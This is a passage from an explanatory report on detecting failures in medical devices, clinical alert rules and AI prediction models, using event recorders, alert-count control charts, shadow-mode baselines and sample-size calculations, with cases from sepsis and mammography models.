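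When a robot stops during surgery, its instruments are still inside the patient, and the team may have to remove them, reposition the patient and continue by hand. In one report that Alemzadeh and colleagues describe, a failed electronic part caused an error that a restart could not clear. The surgeon moved the camera by hand instead of converting to another technique. The operation took very long, the patient lost the carbon dioxide that was holding the operating space open, and an injury followed.

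That stop was a response to a real fault. The study does not show how many of the 536 system errors were false alarms, but a false stop can cost the patient just as much. A manufacturer can reduce false stops by combining several sensors, although some combinations miss more real faults. Suppose each sensor gives a false alarm in 1% of operations and misses 10% of real faults, and the sensors err independently:

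| Rule for stopping the robot | False stops per 10,000 operations | Real faults missed |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor detects a fault | 100 | 10% |
| Either of two sensors detects a fault | 199 | 1% |
| Both of two sensors detect a fault | 1 | 19% |
| At least two of three sensors detect a fault | 3 | 2.8% |

With three sensors, the robot makes far fewer false stops and misses fewer real faults than with one. The benefit depends on the sensors failing for different reasons. Extra dose sensors of the same type would not have helped at Tyler, because the beam would have overwhelmed them all.

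The best response also depends on the fault. If a spark suggests damaged insulation, the robot could cut the current to that instrument and leave the camera and the other arms working. If the robot can no longer determine where an arm is, it should probably hold the arm still and tell the team which one has failed.

### Event recorders

An event recorder stores a device's sensor readings, commands and operator actions, with the time of each. It would have helped most after the first Therac-25 accident at Tyler, when engineers spent a day testing the machine without reproducing the fault. A keystroke record would have shown the operator's quick correction from "x" (X-ray) to "e" (electron), perhaps in time to prevent the second fatal overdose there. Instead, the explanation depended on one operator's memory. At Marietta, the machine could print details of each treatment, but this feature was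 off when the overdose occurred.

The recorder has to store raw measurements as well as what appears on the screen. A copy of the Hamilton display would have recorded "no dose" and supported the wrong conclusion. Leveson and Turner argue that without raw measurements, investigators cannot tell whether a sensor gave a wrong reading, the software sent a wrong command or a part did not move as commanded. After the Hamilton overdose, AECL blamed the switch and added software checks on the switches and the turntable's movement. Leveson and Turner think a software error probably caused the overdose.

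When users asked for a printed record in 1987, AECL replied that the computer did not have enough memory. Storage is much cheaper now, but somebody still has to examine the recordings, and hospitals need access to them so that they do not depend on the manufacturer's account. In the TruDi cases, a recording of the displayed position alongside the endoscope video could show how far that position was from the one seen in the video when the injury occurred. A log of which software functions were running would help show whether the AI was involved.

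## Watching how often alerts fire

A hospital can find out that an alert has failed by counting how often it appears, without checking whether any single alert was right. At the methotrexate hospital, the weekly total fell from 20 to zero. The same approach works for anything a system produces in quantity, such as laboratory results or discharge letters. Working out what the count should have been is difficult, because it also changes with the day of the week, the season and the number of patients.

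### Four malfunctions at one hospital

For their 2016 study, Wright and colleagues plotted daily alert counts for the four malfunctions at Brigham and Women's Hospital described earlier.

The number of thyroid-test reminders for patients on amiodarone declined too slowly for anyone to notice. When the drug's code changed from 40 to 7099, patients already taking it kept the old code in their records, so their doctors still got reminders. The count stayed normal for the first year, then fell as those patients stopped taking the drug and others started under the new code. It jumped in February 2013, when the software team corrected the rule after the failed demonstration.

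That chance discovery led the researchers to graph the counts of all 201 active alerts. One graph showed that the reminder to test two-year-olds for lead, which Massachusetts law requires, had dropped abruptly in 2009, stopped, and resumed abruptly in 2011. Similar reminders for children aged one, three and four had continued as usual. Two conditions, on the child's sex and smoking status, had accidentally been added to the reminder's rule without specifying which values should match, so the software treated both as false for every child. A graph of the daily counts would have revealed this within days.

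The other two malfunctions sent doctors large numbers of spurious alerts, and users reported both quickly. After a software upgrade, a reminder about chlamydia screening that normally fired a few hundred times a day fired more than 3,000 times on a Sunday and again on the Monday. The system produced 1,240,017 alerts of all kinds during that malfunction, compared with the 380,835 the researchers expected. In the other malfunction, the reminder about antiplatelet drugs fired 94,343 times in 19 days, almost four times the expected number. Alert counts did little to help detect these two malfunctions, but they showed how many excess alerts each one produced.

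### Estimating the number of missing alerts

To estimate how many alerts were missing, Wright and colleagues fitted a linear model to each alert's daily counts from before and after the malfunction, with two adjustments:

expected alerts per day = starting level + (growth per day × days elapsed) − weekend reduction

The growth term matters because alert counts usually rise over time. Suppose a reminder appeared 100 times on a typical weekday in January and the count was rising by one a week. If the reminder stopped 20 weeks later, the model would estimate a loss of 120 alerts a day, compared with 100 if it had no growth term. Without the weekend term, the model would predict too many alerts on weekends and too few on weekdays.

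For the whole period of the amiodarone malfunction, the calculation was:

33,293 expected − 23,519 actual = 9,774 missing

The missing alerts are 29% of the expected total. Because the first year was unaffected, the share missing afterward was probably nearer 40%. For the lead-test reminder, the model's estimate works out to about 208 missing alerts a day.

These estimates depend on the assumption that growth was linear. They could also be too high if many patients had missed their tests by the time of the repair, because the reminder would then appear unusually often for a while and raise the model's estimate of the normal rate. A hospital cannot use this method during a failure because the method requires counts from after the repair. A live monitor has to forecast from earlier counts alone.

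The failure probably affected far fewer than 208 children a day. The software generated the lead-test reminder again whenever a new user opened the child's record or somebody changed it, so a single visit could produce several. If each child's visit produced eight reminders, the 208 missing each day would represent 26 children. *The Value of Monitoring Clinical Decision Support Interventions* (Yoshida, Fei and colleagues, 2018) describes a monitoring system at Partners HealthCare, the Boston health system that included Brigham. The system plots two daily graphs for each alert. Staff use the number of patients with an alert to judge whether the rule works as designed, and the number of alerts to judge the burden on clinicians.

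### Control charts

A control chart is a plot of a count or rate over time, with limits that chance alone would rarely cross. The simplest version for alerts assumes that they occur independently and at a steady average rate. Their daily count then follows a Poisson distribution, in which the standard deviation, a measure of the usual spread, equals the square root of the average. The limits are usually three standard deviations from the average:

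limits = average ± 3 × √average

For an alert that fires 1,000 times a day on average, the square root of the average is about 31.6, so the limits, set at three times that distance from the average, are about 905 and 1,095. The daily count for a working alert would fall outside them on roughly one day in 370. If a fault removed 15% of the alerts, the count would drop to about 850, and the chart would almost certainly show it on the first day.

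The chart is much less sensitive for alerts that fire less often:

| Average alerts per day | Lower limit | Upper limit | Drop needed to reach the lower limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 905 | 1,095 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 70 | 130 | 30% |
| 20 | 7 | 33 | 67% |
| 4 | None (−2) | 10 | Impossible |

At four alerts a day, the lower limit is below zero, so the chart would never flag the alert even if it stopped completely. A day with no alerts is weak evidence of a fault, because it has a 1.8% chance (e^−4) even when the alert works. But the chance of three such days in a row is about 6 in a million. If the methotrexate hospital had investigated after three working days without a reminder, it would have detected the failure on day 3 instead of day 290. With the same 10 days for repair, the failure would have affected 4 × 13 = 52 patients instead of 1,200. Even if the hospital monitored 200 reminders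 that each fired about four times a day, investigating after three silent days would cause a false warning only once every few years.

The hospital could also count alerts by the week. The methotrexate reminder fires an average of 20 times a week, which gives a lower limit of about 7, so a week with no reminders would fall below it. This is simpler to set up, but the hospital might have to wait up to a week for the warning.

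### Weekends and extra variation

Suppose an alert fires 1,000 times each weekday and 200 times each weekend day. Its daily average over the week is 771, which gives limits of 688 and 855. Every weekday would be above the upper limit and every weekend day below the lower one, although nothing was wrong. The hospital needs separate limits for weekdays and weekends, or a comparison with the same day in earlier weeks. Public holidays need similar treatment. At Partners, the monitoring program flagged a drop in imaging alerts on 4 July that occurred only because doctors had ordered fewer scans.

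Counts also vary more than the Poisson formula predicts, because alerts are not independent. If five people open one patient's record, they may trigger five alerts, and a flu outbreak can trigger hundreds. Suppose the alert that fires 1,000 times on an average weekday has a standard deviation of 100 rather than 31.6. About a third of ordinary weekdays would fall outside the limits of 905 and 1,095, and staff would soon start ignoring the warnings.

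The remedy is to calculate the limits from the variation on normal days, which here gives 700 and 1,300. These limits cause fewer false warnings but make the chart less sensitive. If a fault removed a fifth of the alerts, most daily counts would still be within the limits.

### Detecting a slow decline

A control chart that tests each day's count separately is poor at detecting a small, lasting drop. If an alert's average falls from 100 firings a day to 90, the count will fall below the lower limit of 70 on only about 1.3% of days, so the first warning will take about 78 days on average.

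A cumulative sum adds up small shortfalls from day to day. The hospital subtracts each day's count from the expected count, less a small allowance for ordinary variation, and adds the result to a running total. If the total would go below zero, it resets to zero. For an alert with an expected count of 100, an allowance of 5 and a warning level of 50, each day adds 95 minus the count. Nine days after the average falls to about 90, the record might look like this:

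| Day | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alerts | 92 | 88 | 97 | 85 | 91 | 89 | 84 | 93 | 86 |
| 95 − alerts | 3 | 7 | −2 | 10 | 4 | 6 | 11 | 2 | 9 |
| Running total | 3 | 10 | 8 | 18 | 22 | 28 | 39 | 41 | 50 |

The running total reaches the warning level on day 9, although none of these counts would look unusual on a control chart. While the alert works normally, each day subtracts 5 on average, so the total stays near zero. Chance would still produce a false warning every two or three years for a single alert, or one or two a week in a hospital with 200 alerts.

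The expected count has to come from a period when someone has confirmed that the alert worked. If staff recalculate it every month from recent data, it will fall along with the actual count during a slow decline like the amiodarone one, and the running total may never build up.

Growth in the number of patients can also hide a decline in the share of eligible patients who get alerts. Suppose a reminder fires for all 100 eligible patients a day. Over three years, the number of eligible patients rises to 150 a day, but a faulty rule leaves out all the additional ones. The count stays at 100 a day, so neither a control chart nor a cumulative sum would reveal the fault. The ratio of alerts to eligible patients would reveal it, because it falls from 100% to 67%.

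That ratio is useful only if the list of eligible patients is compiled independently of the alert. If Brigham had found its amiodarone patients by searching for code 40, the new patients would have been missing from both the alerts and the list, and the ratio would have looked normal. A search by drug name or in the pharmacy's dispensing records would have included them.

Building such a list for every alert takes a lot of work, so some hospitals use a rougher comparison. In *Improving Provider Adoption With Adaptive Clinical Decision Support Surveillance*, Khan, Richardson and colleagues (2019) tracked how often a tool for assessing blood clots in the lungs appeared, as a percentage of all visits. This accounts for changes in the number of visits, but not in the kind of patients who visit.

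### The Oregon study

Kassakian, Yackel and colleagues (2017), in *Clinical decisions support malfunctions in a commercial electronic health record*, looked for malfunctions in five years of alert counts at a 576-bed hospital in Portland, Oregon. The 226 rules they examined had been active for a combined 8,300 months. One researcher looked at a graph of each rule's alert counts and picked out 21 rules with unusual patterns. After searching change records and questioning analysts, pharmacists and clinical staff, the team confirmed four malfunctions, found innocent explanations for eight patterns, and could not explain the other nine.

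Neither users nor analysts had noticed any of the four malfunctions before the study:

- An alert that directed doctors to a standard set of orders for enoxaparin, an anticoagulant, fell from between 60 and 100 a month to fewer than 10. The rule responded to a dummy drug entry, and routine maintenance had put the real entry on the list that doctors searched.
- A reminder to give flu vaccines before discharge was missing for two winters because nobody switched it on. The analyst who normally did so was on leave both times.
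- A reminder to record the height of patients with blood cancers, which doctors need for calculating chemotherapy doses, stopped in March 2014 after the hospital closed the department's entry in the EHR.
- A reminder about antiplatelet drugs at least doubled in October 2010, on the day someone edited its list of drugs. The edit should have reduced the number of reminders, and nobody could explain the increase.

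At a rate of four malfunctions in 8,300 alert-months, a hospital with 200 alerts would have about one malfunction a year. If all nine unexplained patterns were also malfunctions, it would have nearly four a year. Both figures leave out faults that did not visibly change the graph.

The unexplained cases suggest that early detection also makes the cause of a failure easier to find. Staff at the hospital usually overwrote the old version of a rule when they edited it, and the researchers were looking for causes up to five years later. They thought the cases would have been much easier to explain in near real time. The date on which a count changes can help identify the cause, as with the antiplatelet edit, but only while somebody can still find out what happened that day.

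Kassakian and colleagues also tested control charts on the same data. Their charts flagged a rule if it met any of four conditions:

1. One count was more than three standard deviations from the average.
2. Two of three consecutive counts were more than two standard deviations from the average, on the same side.
3. Eight or more consecutive counts were on the same side of the average.
4. Six or more consecutive counts rose or fell steadily.

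Only 154 rules (68%) had a long enough stable period for a chart. Among these, the charts flagged 18 of the 19 patterns that the researcher had picked out by eye, a sensitivity of 95%. Eleven of the 18 met only the condition of a run of eight counts on one side, so a chart that checked only for extreme single counts would have missed those 11. The flu reminder was unsuitable for a chart because it was meant to be off for part of every year.

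Of the 62 rules the charts flagged, 44 had looked normal to the researcher. The positive predictive value was therefore 29%, but this is the share of flagged rules whose graphs looked odd to one person. The team confirmed a malfunction in three of the 62, or about 5%. The real share could be higher, because nobody investigated the 44 and some of the unexplained patterns may have been malfunctions.

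### Automated searches

More elaborate statistical models can replace the control chart. *Using statistical anomaly detection models to find clinical decision support malfunctions* (Ray, McEvoy and colleagues, 2018) compared six. Several look for the date when an alert's average level changed. Another, ARIMA, forecasts each count from earlier ones, and another allows for seasonal patterns before searching for outliers. All six found known malfunctions in four decision support systems, according to a summary in *Unsupervised anomaly detection of implausible electronic health records*. This is a fairly easy test, since a model that flagged every alert would also pass it, so a hospital choosing between the models would need to know how many false warnings each one produces.

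The program at Partners runs once a week and covers about 570 alerts and other decision support tools. For each one, it fits a forecasting model and measures, on a scale from 0 to 1, how heavily the model relies on the most recent counts. Older counts predict a steady alert well but are of little use if the alert has just changed. The program flags any alert that scores above 0.3. When Yoshida and colleagues checked it against 380 graphs that two of them had classified by eye, it found 75% of the unusual ones, and 30% of the graphs it flagged were unusual.

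This program flagged the loss of advice on imaging orders, apparently the same four-day outage listed in Wright and colleagues' 2018 collection of malfunctions. Yoshida and colleagues say that some users might even have welcomed the change, and that it could have lasted indefinitely without monitoring. A weekly check finds a sudden failure after three or four days on average. For an alert that normally fires more than 1,000 times a day, a daily control chart would have shown the problem the next morning.

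From November 2016 to September 2017, the program produced 128 warnings, fewer than three a week. Staff reviewed 97 of them:

| Result of the review | Warnings |
|---|---|
| Real change, and the rule needed revision | 5 |
| Real change, but no action needed | 63 |
| False warning | 24 |
| Still under investigation | 5 |

About 5% of the reviewed warnings led to a revision, similar to the share of flagged rules in Oregon that had confirmed malfunctions. Both hospitals therefore reviewed roughly 20 warnings for each fault they confirmed. That workload may be reasonable if most reviews take a few minutes, but neither study reports how long the reviews took.

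*A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues, 2025) describes how Mayo Clinic screened about 1,500 alerts that interrupt the user's work, using data from January to June 2023. The team ranked the alerts by how often users overrode them and looked for times when the frequency at least doubled or halved. A panel of more than 30 experts then reviewed the results in a single session. Eleven alerts accounted for nearly half of all overrides. The frequency was stable for eight of these and had risen sharply for three.

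One of the three alerts warned staff that a patient with an infection was not under the right isolation precautions. It began firing more often in April 2023, around the time Mayo stopped requiring everyone to wear masks. Technical staff found no error in the rule. The increase reflected a real problem, but it took interviews to explain it. Bedside nurses, many of them new, were overriding the alert because they thought responding to it was the infection control team's job. Al Wahsh and colleagues recommended showing the alert only to that team.

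Mayo's method is better at finding excessive alerts than missing ones. Nobody can override an alert that does not appear, so an alert that stops firing falls to the bottom of the ranking. A decline as slow as the amiodarone alert's would also probably not halve the count within six months.

### What counts cannot show

Monitoring alert counts detects changes, so it cannot catch a rule that has been faulty since its first day unless someone knows how often the rule should fire. More than half of the malfunctions in the 2018 collection had been present from the start. At Partners, a user reported that a student nurse had given a dose too soon after the previous one and received no warning. The rule had never worked for student nurses, so its count had not dropped.

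Partners looks for such faults by running each new alert in shadow mode for at least two weeks. The alert works on live data, but clinicians do not see it. Staff compare how often it fires with the number of patients who have the relevant condition. One reminder, to record the main reason for a patient's hospital stay, would have appeared for more than 1,000 patients a day. Staff checked individual records and found that the rule was also being applied in emergency departments and surgical areas, where it was not meant to be. Restricting it to admitted patients cut the number by about 80%. Of 248 new or revised alerts and other tools that had already passed formal tests, 92 (37%) turned out at this stage to have a malfunction or significant room for improvement.

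Staff can also check records to estimate how many alerts are wrong. If 60 randomly chosen alerts in a row prove correct, staff can be about 95% confident that fewer than 5% of alerts are wrong, because a rule with 5% wrong alerts would pass this check only about 5% of the time (0.95^60). This check doesn't detect missed alerts, so staff also have to look for patients who should have triggered the alert but did not.

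Errors can cancel out in an alert count. If a rule misses 50 patients a day and fires for 50 others by mistake, its count is the same as if it had made no errors. When Partners refined a reminder about preventing blood clots, one change added alerts for patients the rule had missed and another removed spurious ones, so the rule became more accurate while its count stayed about the same. An alert with the wrong text or dose will also have a normal count.

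*Applying an Empirical Taxonomy to Alert Malfunctions in a Pragmatic Trial* (2025) describes eight malfunctions in a single alert for patients with chronic kidney disease and high blood pressure. Most were errors in the alert's design or construction. The researchers monitored how often the alert fired, but they traced the causes mainly by reading clinicians' comments and reviewing patients' records.

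Counts can also look normal when alerts arrive too late to be useful. Rubins, Wright and colleagues argue in *Importance of clinical decision support system response time monitoring* (2019) that hospitals should monitor how long decision support takes to respond as well as how often it fires.

Some of the most important alerts fire too rarely for counting them to reveal a failure quickly. A warning about a dangerous but unusual combination of drugs might appear once a month on average. A working rule would have a 0.25% chance of producing no warnings in six months, so a hospital that waited for stronger evidence of a failure could leave patients unprotected for more than half a year. It is faster to enter the drug combination for a fictional patient and see whether the warning appears.

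## Checking the accuracy of an AI model after it goes into use

To measure a model's accuracy, a hospital has to compare its outputs with reference results such as biopsies, because alert counts do not show whether the model flags the right patients. The hospital also needs to know how accurate the model was at the start, which measure to use, and how large a drop it should act on.

### Recording a baseline in shadow mode

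A vendor's published accuracy is a poor baseline because it comes from other hospitals' patients. A hospital can obtain its own baseline by running the model in shadow mode, with its output hidden from clinicians. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) describes a shadow run of version 2 of a sepsis model from the EHR supplier Epic at Mass General Brigham, a Boston health system. The health system had trained the model on about 250,000 of its own past hospital stays and emergency visits.

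From March to August 2024, the software gave every adult in the hospitals a score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes and stored the scores where clinicians couldn't see them. The researchers compared the scores with outcomes in 198,494 encounters. They identified sepsis with an automated search of the records, and read 35 randomly chosen records to confirm that the search worked.

No clinician saw the scores, so the model could not influence treatment and the comparison was fair. But the run did not include a winter, when flu and other infections might make more patients look septic. It also could not show how clinicians would respond to the alerts.

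A shadow run can reveal a badly chosen threshold, the score above which the model flags a patient, before it affects anyone. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, ran Google's mammography model silently at 12 London sites belonging to two screening services. The 2023 run used a threshold based on data from 2016. In roughly the first two weeks, the model would have recalled 11.3% of women at one service and 12.3% at the other for further tests, compared with 3.8% and 5.3% for the first human reader. After the researchers adjusted the threshold, the model's recall rates for the next four weeks were 6.7% and 10%.

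### Choosing a measure

Sensitivity is the share of patients with the disease whom the model flags. It is the most direct measure of missed patients, but a model could reach 100% by flagging everyone. A hospital therefore also needs the positive predictive value, the share of flagged patients who have the disease. At a threshold of 9, the Mass General Brigham model flagged 82.4% of the encounters with sepsis. But 11.4% of the encounters it flagged involved sepsis, so staff would have had to assess about nine flagged patients to find one with sepsis.

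Researchers often report the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). This is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with the disease a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random scores would give an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect model would have an AUROC of 1. The AUROC does not depend on the threshold, so it is convenient for comparing hospitals but can't be used to detect a bad threshold. In London, the AUROC stayed at 0.98 even though the model recalled two to three times as many women as the first reader did.

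The definition of the disease also affects the result. Dutta and colleagues judged the same scores against three definitions of sepsis:

| Definition | Main use | Encounters with sepsis | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | Clinical research | 5,832 | 0.89 |
| SEP-1 | Reporting of hospital quality | 2,366 | 0.94 |
| Adult Sepsis Event | Public health surveillance | 3,881 | 0.85 |

If a hospital used SEP-1 for its baseline and the Adult Sepsis Event for a later check, the model would seem to have got much worse even though only the definition of sepsis had changed.

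A model that scores patients repeatedly can be evaluated by patient or by individual score. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* points out that many researchers judge such models only by patient, counting a patient as detected if any score before the onset of sepsis crosses the threshold. At the University of Michigan, where the typical patient had 93 scores, version 2 of the Epic model had an AUROC of 0.82 by this method. When researchers instead tested whether each score predicted sepsis within the next four hours, the AUROC was 0.75 and the positive predictive value fell from 13% to 2%. The 2% figure is closer to what a nurse would experience if every high score set off an alert.

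### The Epic sepsis model

A prediction also has to arrive in time to be useful. Epic released the first version of its sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested it on 38,455 hospitalisations in Michigan, 7% of which involved sepsis, leaving out scores that came after a clinician had intervened. The model scored a patient with sepsis higher than one without it 63% of the time. Epic's fact sheet listed 76% to 83%, according to *Epic’s widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds* (Becker's Hospital Review).

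One likely reason for the gap is that the model used antibiotic orders as a predictor. A doctor who orders antibiotics already suspects an infection, so a score that rises afterwards may be accurate but adds no information for the doctor. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes a later evaluation of 77,000 adults, in which the model appeared accurate when researchers included predictions made after patients had received tests or treatments for sepsis.

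At other hospitals, the first version of the Epic sepsis model had an AUROC of between 0.47, slightly worse than chance, and 0.83. TechTarget reports that a review of studies up to August 2025 found an average AUROC of 0.65. The model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*.

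Epic released version 2 of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, and hospitals can tune it to their own records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared the two versions in 227,091 encounters at four US health systems. Version 2 produced the alerts while version 1 ran silently, so both scored the same patients. Version 2 did better at every site, with an AUROC between 0.82 and 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for version 1.

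Version 2 also seems less dependent on doctors' suspicions. When the researchers counted only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, a body fluid culture or a lactate test (used to assess the severity of sepsis), its AUROC fell only slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90. But in Boston, Dutta and colleagues found that counting only scores from before the lactate order reduced the AUROC from 0.89 to 0.75, although a similar restriction for cultures or antibiotics made no difference.

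The four-system study also shows why each hospital needs its own baseline. To flag 60% of encounters with sepsis, Michigan needed a threshold of 14, while Emory Healthcare in Georgia needed 37. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold, it would have missed more than 40% of its sepsis encounters. Even the local figures are incomplete, because the analysis excluded 9.8% to 30.1% of sepsis encounters, depending on the site. In these encounters, the patients met the criteria within an hour and had no blood count yet. Epic reported in August 2025 that 731 hospitals were using version 2 and that more than 100 healthcare organisations still used version 1.

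### Obtaining reference results

Reference results can come from pathology reports, patient follow-up or automatic searches of patients' records. For imaging models, a hospital may ask radiologists to label past scans. Labeling takes so much work that most such reviews cover only a small share of cases, according to Fang, Johnston and colleagues (2025) in *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI*. Language models can extract diagnoses from radiologists' written reports more quickly, but they repeat any mistake in the report.

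A report is also a poor reference if the radiologist saw the model's output before writing it. If the model misses a small bleed and the radiologist trusts it, the two will agree and the error will count as a correct result. A hospital can reduce this problem by having a second radiologist read a random sample of scans without seeing the model's output or the first report.

*Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes the shortage of reference results as a central difficulty and suggests research into methods that choose the most informative cases to label. For example, a hospital might label only scans on which the model was unsure. The model probably makes more errors than average on these scans, so the hospital would need to allow for this selection when estimating accuracy.

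### How many patients a check needs

The number of patients with the disease usually limits how quickly a hospital can detect a fall in sensitivity. Suppose that a mammography model's sensitivity was 90% in shadow mode and the hospital wants to know if it has fallen to 80%. The hospital accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real fall. The standard formula is:

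patients needed = [(1.645 × √(p₀ × (1 − p₀)) + 0.842 × √(p₁ × (1 − p₁))) ÷ (p₀ − p₁)]²

Here p₀ is the baseline sensitivity and p₁ is the lower one. The number 1.645 corresponds to the 5% chance of a false alarm in a one-sided test, which looks only for a fall, and 0.842 corresponds to the 80% chance of detection. With these figures:

[(1.645 × 0.3 + 0.842 × 0.4) ÷ 0.1]² ≈ 69

All 69 must have cancer, because patients without it provide no information about sensitivity. If 7 in every 1,000 screening examinations find a cancer, the hospital needs 69 ÷ 0.007, or about 9,900 examinations. Smaller falls take much longer to detect:

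| Sensitivity falls from 90% to | Patients with cancer needed | Screening examinations needed |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 20 | 2,900 |
| 80% | 69 | 9,900 |
| 85% | 253 | 36,000 |

The assumed rate of 7 cancers per 1,000 is realistic. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* reports 5.7 per 1,000 in Germany without AI and 6.7 with it. In the five UK services that supplied past mammograms to Kelly and colleagues, screening found 8.0 per 1,000. The corresponding number of examinations would range from about 8,600 at the highest of these rates to 12,100 at the lowest.

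A single service may need months to reach 69 cases. *A Prospective Analysis of Screen Detected Cancers Recalled and Not Recalled* (Smith, Walker-Stabeler and colleagues, 2024) describes a silent run of a mammography model in South Birmingham. Over eight months, human readers recalled 416 women, and 78 of them had breast cancer. At that rate, finding 69 cancers would take about seven months, plus the wait for the last biopsies. The 12 London sites found 73 cancers in about six weeks, so hospitals can shorten the wait by pooling their results. Sepsis is much more common. Michigan recorded 1,345 sepsis encounters in four months, or 69 about every six days.

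The hospital also needs a rule for when to act. With 69 cancers, it could investigate if the model missed 12 or more. A model that still had 90% sensitivity would miss that many about 4% of the time, and one that had fallen to 80% would do so about 75% of the time. That 75% chance of detecting the drop is slightly below the planned 80% because the formula is an approximation. The formula also treats the baseline sensitivity as exact. If the hospital estimated the baseline from a sample of the same size, each sample would need about 157 patients with cancer.

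Dolin and colleagues recommend setting a limit in advance for the largest acceptable fall in performance. Without one, a large hospital might raise an alarm over a difference that is statistically significant but too small to matter to patients. Repeated checks also make false alarms more likely. A hospital that tests every month, with a 5% chance of a false alarm each time, has a 46% chance of at least one in a year (1 − 0.95^12). It can reduce this risk by requiring stronger evidence at each check or using a method designed for repeated testing, but either makes a real fall harder to detect quickly.

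### Missed patients who never get the test

Sensitivity can look high simply because nobody finds the patients whom the model missed. If no reader recalls a woman whom the model cleared, her cancer enters the records only if it causes symptoms or a later screening finds it. Kelly and colleagues followed 115,973 women for 39 months, long enough to include the next routine screening:

| When the cancer came to light | Cancers | Share flagged by the model at the first screening |
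|---|---|---|
| At the first screening | 876 | 91.3% |
| Between screenings | 336 | 25.0% |
| At the next screening | 789 | 25.1% |
| All | 2,001 | 54.1% |

A hospital that counted only cancers found at the first screening would put the model's sensitivity at 91%. Including cancers found during the full follow-up lowers it to 54%. Some of those later cancers were probably too small to see at the first screening or had not yet developed, so not every miss was necessarily a mistake. The first human reader's sensitivity over the full follow-up was 43.7%. If a model got worse at detecting faint cancers, its sensitivity based only on cancers found at the first screening might barely change.

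If the confirming test is safe and cheap, the hospital can offer it to a random sample of patients whom the model cleared. Suppose a model flags 100 patients, 45 of whom have the disease, and clears 900. If nobody tests the 900, the model's sensitivity appears to be 100%. If staff test 90 of them and find one case, they can estimate that there are about ten cases among the 900. Sensitivity is then roughly 45 ÷ 55, or 82%. One case is too few for a precise estimate, but it shows that the model misses some patients.

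### Treatment that prevents the predicted event

A correct warning can look wrong if doctors act on it successfully. Suppose a hospital first runs a model in shadow mode, where doctors do not see its alerts. The model flags 100 patients as likely to need intensive care, and 40 of them do, as do 10 patients it did not flag. Its sensitivity is therefore 40 ÷ 50, or 80%. The hospital then turns on the alerts, and doctors treat the next 100 flagged patients early. Only 10 of them need intensive care, along with 10 unflagged patients, so the measured sensitivity falls to 10 ÷ 20, or 50%. The model is as accurate as before, and its alerts have kept 30 patients out of intensive care.

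Sepsis alerts can also make a model appear more accurate than it is. The Sepsis-3 definition requires a suspected infection, which researchers identify from orders for cultures and antibiotics. If an alert prompts a doctor to place those orders for a patient whose organ trouble has another cause, researchers may count the patient as a sepsis case and the alert as correct. In the four-system study, the rate of sepsis stayed close to past levels after version 2 began producing alerts. That makes a large effect in either direction less likely, although opposite effects could have cancelled out.

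This is another reason to keep the shadow-mode baseline, because the hospital collected it before anyone could respond to the model. After launch, the hospital can record whether clinicians acted on each warning and what they found when they examined the patient. It could also hide the output for a small random group of patients to keep a fair comparison, but this would be hard to justify if the hospital believed that the alerts saved lives.

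### Averages that hide a failing group

The Boston model had an overall AUROC of 0.89, but its performance differed widely between groups. The AUROC was 0.92 among people who went home from the emergency department and 0.75 among those admitted from it, who accounted for 4,328 of the 5,832 sepsis encounters. More than two-thirds of all encounters ended with the patient going home. Many of these patients were probably easy to tell apart from someone with sepsis, which raised the overall AUROC without helping doctors with the harder cases.

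A model's recall rate can also differ between groups of patients scanned on different equipment. In the UK mammograms from before the London trial, Google's model recalled 6.3% of women whose images came from an older Hologic machine and 10.9% of those whose images came from a newer one. Only 4,692 of the 82,532 women had images from the newer machine, so the combined rate was 6.6%, which doesn't reveal the difference.

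Checking each group separately takes far more patients. If a group makes up a tenth of those screened, the hospital needs about 99,000 examinations to collect 69 cancers in that group. The hospital may have to accept a less certain result or track a more common event than cancer, such as recalls.

### A mammography model and a software upgrade

A high recall rate revealed a failure of Mia, a commercial mammography model, in Grampian, north-east Scotland. Researchers there tested it on 55,916 examinations from 2016 to 2019. Mia gives each examination a score between 0 and 1. With the vendor's standard threshold, it would have recalled 47.7% of the women, whereas the screening service had recalled 5.0%. The vendor, Kheiron Medical Technologies, then used a sample of local examinations to set a higher threshold.

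When the researchers plotted Mia's monthly recall rate for each mammography machine, they saw sudden jumps on different dates. Each jump coincided with an upgrade of the machine's own software from version 1.7 to 1.8, according to information stored with the images. Mia would have recalled between 8.3% and 13.2% of women a month before the upgrades, and between 23.8% and 38.6% afterwards. Nobody had changed Mia, and the first human reader's recall rate stayed in roughly the same range.

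Kheiron set separate thresholds for the two software versions, 0.2712 and 0.4319. This lowered the overall recall rate to 13.0%, and Mia flagged 91.4% of the cancers that screening had found. The first reader flagged 86.1% but recalled only 5.4% of women, so even with the new thresholds, Mia would have caused many more recalls.

Watching the recall rate can reveal a failure much sooner than waiting for cancer diagnoses. Suppose a service examines 50 women a day and the model normally recalls 10% of them. The upper limit on a control chart would be about 11 recalls a day. If the rate rose to 30%, the count would have about an 86% chance of exceeding this limit on the first day.

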